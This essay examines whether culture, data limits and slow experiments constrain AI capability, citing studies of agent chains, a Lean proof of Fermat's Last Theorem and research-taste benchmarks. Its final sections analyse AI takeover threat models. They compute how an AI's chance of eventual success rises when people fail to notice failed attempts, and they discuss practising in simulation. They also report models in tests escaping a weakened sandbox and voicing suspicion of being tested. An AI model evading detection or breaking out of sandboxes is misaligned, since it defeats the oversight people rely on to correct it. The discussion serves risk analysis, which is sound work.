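The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that culture explains human success. He calls the rival idea the Martian intuition, after a film in which an astronaut stranded on Mars survives by working everything out scientifically. People who share this intuition expect a cleverer machine to be more powerful. Levy thinks the fate of expeditions like Franklin's shows that the intuition is false, so we should distrust the expectation too. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, similarly argues that even one individual's intelligence depends on institutions and on knowledge passed down by others.

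Levy considers the reply that people need culture only because their minds have flaws, and that engineers could build a machine without those flaws. Scientists, for instance, look harder for evidence for their own theories than for evidence against them. This bias benefits a scientific community, because each scientist eagerly looks for mistakes in rival theories. A machine without the bias might not need a community. But Levy doubts that engineers could remove every such flaw. Almost any fact might bear on a decision, even one as simple as where to eat, so every thinker needs shortcuts that will sometimes mislead it.

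This argument applies best to a machine that relies on processing power alone. Levy sees no obstacle to AIs developing cumulative culture and thinks they might then improve it faster than people can, perhaps by testing new practices in simulations.

Vinding gives a different reason to expect a smaller gap. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves over generations, while chimpanzees have neither. Vinding describes gaining each of these as a step from zero to one, which can't happen twice. An AI could improve on human physics, but people already predict the motions of the planets accurately, so the improvement would matter less than acquiring physics in the first place. People could also understand much about such an AI, because it would obey physical and economic principles they already know.

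However, one group can be much more powerful than another without having an ability the other completely lacks. The industrial societies of the nineteenth century conquered many peoples who also had language and cumulative technology, and having more technology was often enough to do so.

Vinding also uses chess to question whether all humans fall in a narrow band near the bottom of a long scale of ability. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating is 2,882, and the best possible program might reach about 3,600. By this measure, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But with a lead of about 700 points, the program would score roughly 98 percent in a match against that human, so a gap that is small relative to the full range can still be decisive. Vinding says that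 chess does not represent all abilities and that this argument does not justify complacency about AI.

*Limits to Learning*, another LessWrong post, argues that every mind is short of data, and that people get most of theirs from earlier generations. A bigger brain or a bigger model learns more from the same observations, but with diminishing returns. The post asks whether readers would prefer an IQ of 400 or immediate access to the next fifty years of research papers. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, surpassed centuries of human experience within days, but it could produce unlimited practice games by playing itself, and data outside games arrive much more slowly.

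The post also claims that humans and chimpanzees barely differ in individual intelligence, which is hard to believe after the failure to raise the chimpanzee Viki as a human child. But even if that claim is wrong, data could limit what an AI can achieve.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute the growth of human power to better tools and knowledge, and see AI as one more tool. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than such people in most areas.

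They accept that chess is an exception, since a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. They expect few such exceptions, because few real tasks need superhuman speed. But where people must defer to an AI, they share its power only if it does what they want. The claim that people with AI can match any AI therefore assumes that the AI they use is reliable.

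### What an AI would start with

Unlike Franklin's crew, an AI would have the knowledge of the people around it. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that language models already absorb far more text than anyone could read. Another adds that training such a model in 1950, even with the necessary code and computers, might have achieved little because there was no internet to learn from. If so, AI owes much of its ability to human culture, as people do. That supports Levy's account of where ability comes from, but it also means that AI has already acquired much of what he thought a purely intelligent machine would lack.

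Writing doesn't capture everything people know. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, so an AI can't get it by reading. Levy describes how missing knowledge harmed the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861, its members ate cakes that Aboriginal people had made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. They later made their own, grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water as they had seen the Aboriginal people do, but they left out the earlier step of roasting the seeds. Their cakes satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. An AI that learns a craft from incomplete descriptions could make the same kind of mistake.

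AI has a clearer advantage in copying. One of the commenters writes that a human expert needs 20 to 30 years of training, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. In Henrich's model, small populations lose skills because they copy them imperfectly, but exact copying would let even a single AI preserve a skill indefinitely. But exact copying doesn't improve a skill, so identical copies would need another source of new ideas.

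A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post imagined ten trillion able people, each running at 100 times human speed. Each would do a year's thinking in less than four days. There would be more than a thousand of these minds for every living person, and together they would do over 100,000 times as much thinking as humanity does now. If something like this is possible, it's no comfort that humans owe their success to culture, numbers and time, because AI would have more of all three. But the commenter claims only that it will be possible eventually, without saying how soon, and the scenario assumes that so many minds could work together well.

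In the discussion of chimpanzees, one participant argues that AI can only improve on humans in speed, because a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and humans already do. But a large enough difference in speed may matter as much as a difference in kind. Another participant imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be overwhelmed by the changes after a few such days.

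### Whether AI agents build on one another's work

Copying a model preserves what it learned in training. Something an agent discovers later, while doing a job, may exist only in its record of that job, in which case other agents have to learn it from the record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of this knowledge reaches other agents.

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt, or life, earned a score from 0 to 5. Some agents played eight lives in a row and remembered all of them. Others formed chains of eight, in which each agent played one life and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next.

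All six language models that Liu tested learned less in a chain of agents than when a single agent remembered all its earlier lives. For four of them, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. The chains still accumulated knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two strongest models, averaged 1.96 with no information from earlier lives. In the last four lives, it averaged 3.77 in a chain and 4.41 when one agent remembered everything.

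To find out where the rest was lost, Liu varied what each agent could read. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's results in the ten worlds where its chains had lost the most:

| What each agent had from earlier lives | Average score in the last four lives |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note by a writer who could read the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
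| Its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as an agent that had lived through it. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When a note stated a fact correctly, the next note did too 89 percent of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time. Working out some rules requires comparing observations from several lives, which no agent in an ordinary chain could do.

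AI agents have an advantage over human apprentices in learning from a predecessor, because people can't hand over a complete record of their experience. The advantage may shrink on long jobs if the record becomes too large for a successor to use. People may also be better than AI agents at writing notes. Liu cites a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But the human players didn't face a new layout in every life, so the human and AI results aren't directly comparable.

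In other experiments, AI agents have learned from one another what they could not discover alone. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong language models developed new languages, and weaker models that could not construct such languages learned some of them. The inventions came from other AIs, whereas human trainers supplied them in the experiments with chimpanzees and bumblebees.

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had groups of small models solve mathematics problems, check one another's answers, store the ones that passed and train on them. Their average benchmark scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, and checking one another's work was the main reason the gains lasted.

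Agents accumulate culture less reliably when they have no set task. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents had to find food on a grid and died after at most 100 time steps, but they could write texts that outlasted them. In the standard version, populations survived for 1,671 steps on average, each agent wrote about five texts, and later texts built on earlier ones. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote nearly ten texts each but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after about 108 steps. With plentiful food and a longer memory, populations lasted only 419 steps. It's hard to say how much of this culture was new, because the agents had learned from human writing and another AI model judged which texts built on which.

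### Whether AIs would need human diversity

Levy's main reason for optimism is that groups think better when their members disagree. He argues that AIs would have a reason to keep people alive and flourishing, because human cultures are a ready source of different ideas.

Some evidence supports his premise that AIs may lack diversity. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared groups of AI agents with groups of people searching a grid. The AI agents copied their neighbours far more often than people did and ended up much less spread out. But the agents all used the same model, and changing one sentence of their starting instructions affected the group's payoff more than three times as much as changing who could see whom.

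The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes agents abandoning correct answers to agree with the majority. It also describes a remedy that works for both people and AI, which is to let group members explore separately at first and add connections between them later.

These results suggest that designers can increase diversity among AIs without involving people, and Levy accepts that AIs might learn to simulate it. Even if they can't, his argument still has a gap, because an AI that valued human ideas would have a reason to keep some people thinking, but not necessarily to let them make the decisions.

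### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics provides the most impressive case of AI agents accumulating knowledge. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected to spend years rewriting it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude did it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

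Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared record of which theorems they had stated, which they had proved, and how the theorems depended on one another. Each theorem also had a plain-language description so agents could find and reuse one another's results. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build this system, says that people and AI agents can use it to work on the same project in parallel.

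Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how AI agents corrected one another. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's plan, and the second agent dropped the plan after checking the point. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

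In November, a team of 1,000 agents running a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, did the job in 30 hours, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. That is about nine times as fast, though part of the speedup may come from the better model.

The agents relied on a great deal of inherited knowledge. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, used a large library of mathematics that people had already put into Lean, and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Anthropic contrasts the project with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new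 mathematics. The Fermat project is therefore better evidence that AI agents can organise and extend inherited knowledge than that they can succeed without it.

### Quick checks and slow trials

The proof checker Lean made it much easier for agents to build on each other's work. Once Lean accepts a proof, any other agent can safely use the theorem without knowing how the proof works. A cook who adds ash to maize also relies on something she can't explain, but she has no quick way to check that it works. AI should accumulate knowledge fastest where a computer can test each attempt, as in mathematics, games and much of programming.

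Where trials are slow, an AI can still gain by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run, and the same AI programmer carried them out on a single processor. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem, meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small or large.

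The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled only about every 15 months and show no acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a good result is therefore improving faster than the result itself. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified answers, which many important problems lack.

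Slow trials limit the benefit of fast thinking. Suppose that developing a new material takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for tests. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast reduces the four years to about two weeks, but the project still takes just over six years. If the AI also chooses tests 2.3 times as efficiently, the testing takes 2.6 years. Running tests side by side would save more time, but only where one test doesn't depend on the result of another.

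Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned chess from practice games in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Both improved through a cycle in which better technology produced better data, which improved the technology. But each round with real cars had to be small enough to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on learning about medicine or economic policy, because societies will not and should not let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people.

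In some areas, existing knowledge can replace trial and error. Fable 5.2 designed a voice-assistant hub, a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet with a circuit-board maker, and Mediasat reports that all three worked without electrical changes. This counts against the claim in *Limits to Learning* that success in the real world nearly always requires failing first. But people understand circuits very well, and an AI can learn from their past failures.

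Sometimes nobody can reliably tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Anthropic built a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. The company estimates that other human researchers would agree with those answers only 77 percent of the time. An AI can't improve at a task like this by quick trial and error unless someone finds a better measure of success.

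Slow trials don't give people an advantage over AI, because people have to wait for the same results. An AI that learns more from each trial would still pull ahead of people working without it, though more slowly than in mathematics.

### Trial and error against people who respond

Humans improved their methods over thousands of years against animals that did not understand those methods. A mammoth that escaped from a trap could not explain the trap to other herds. Hunters who failed could usually try again. An AI acting against human wishes would face opponents who could investigate a failure, warn one another and change their defences before the next attempt.

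*Limits to Learning* concludes that no single AI could take over the world in one sudden move. Nobody has done it before, so the AI would have no record to learn from and would have to collect the data by trying and "conspicuously failing". Calling the AI superintelligent does not explain how it would know what to do. The post adds that avoiding attention is also a skill that requires practice.

The strength of this argument depends on how often people notice failures. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that people notice each failure with probability d and then stop the AI for good. If they don't notice, it tries again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is

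p / [p + (1 − p)d]

| Chance that people notice a failure | Eventual success if each attempt has a 1% chance | Eventual success if each attempt has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 2% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% | 71% |
| 1% | 50% | 96% |

If people notice every failure, the AI gets only one attempt, but if they notice one in ten, it gets about ten on average. This calculation leaves out what the AI can learn from each attempt, which would favour the AI. It also leaves out the possibility that people strengthen their defences for other reasons in the meantime.

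One reply to the argument is that an AI could raise its chance of success on the first real attempt by practising in simulation. *Limits to Learning* answers that simulation works for Go because people invented the game and its rules are complete, while reality has details that no simulation includes. But the same post mentions that astronauts trained exhaustively in simulations before they walked on the Moon, so an imperfect simulation can still be very useful. Spacecraft obey well-known laws, however. It is much harder to simulate accurately how people and institutions would respond to something unprecedented, and the people might change their behaviour once the attempt began.

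Another reply is that failures may go unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer. The tool went into use with this error even though nobody was trying to hide it.

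Recent tests of Claude give some support to both sides. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on tasks that Anthropic set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to restrict what a model can do. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the tests, compared with 3.1 percent for the newer Mythos 5.2, as we would expect if developers notice problems and correct them. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than most recent Claude models to state that it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

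A third reply is that much useful trial and error is ordinary work. An AI that helps to run businesses learns how organisations make decisions and how people react to mistakes, whatever its aims. It can learn this without failing at anything forbidden. Early farmers also gained power over other species mostly while pursuing other goals, such as producing more food. But this experience would only partly prepare an AI for open conflict, in which people would stop cooperating with it.

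### Which side corrects faster

Even if an AI could make several attempts, people would be learning too. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argues that agents who watch a system closely and keep correcting it can undo the influence of a much cleverer agent that intervenes only occasionally. In the pinball example, a player who pushes the ball at every bounce could easily cancel someone else's small push from ten bounces earlier. Bacteria and rabbits have also resisted human control by adapting quickly, without understanding what people were doing.

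Whether this favours people depends on which side responds faster. Raising production of sterile screwworm flies, for example, took 19 months. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could revise its plans many times in that period. People can shorten the delay by automating part of the response. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers that stop an AI system when it crosses a safety threshold, limits on what it can access, and designs that let people reverse its actions. An automatic response can be very fast, but it works only against problems its designers thought to measure.

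Intelligence doesn't decide every conflict. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes two drivers heading toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly can't turn the wheel will beat a rational opponent, however clever the opponent is. People could use the same principle by committing in advance to shut down any AI that breaks certain rules, as long as they still can.

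People might lose that ability without any sudden attempt to take it away. *Limits to Learning* argues that a single AI is no threat to humanity's existence but that a group of AIs could be one. If many AI agents run part of the economy, they could develop a culture of their own that people can't follow. People would depend on them and gradually forget how to manage without them, which would give the agents great bargaining power. There would be no failed attempt to alert people, so they would have to recognise a slow trend while they could still reverse it. That is difficult, as it would have been for hunters whose herds shrank by 1 percent a year.
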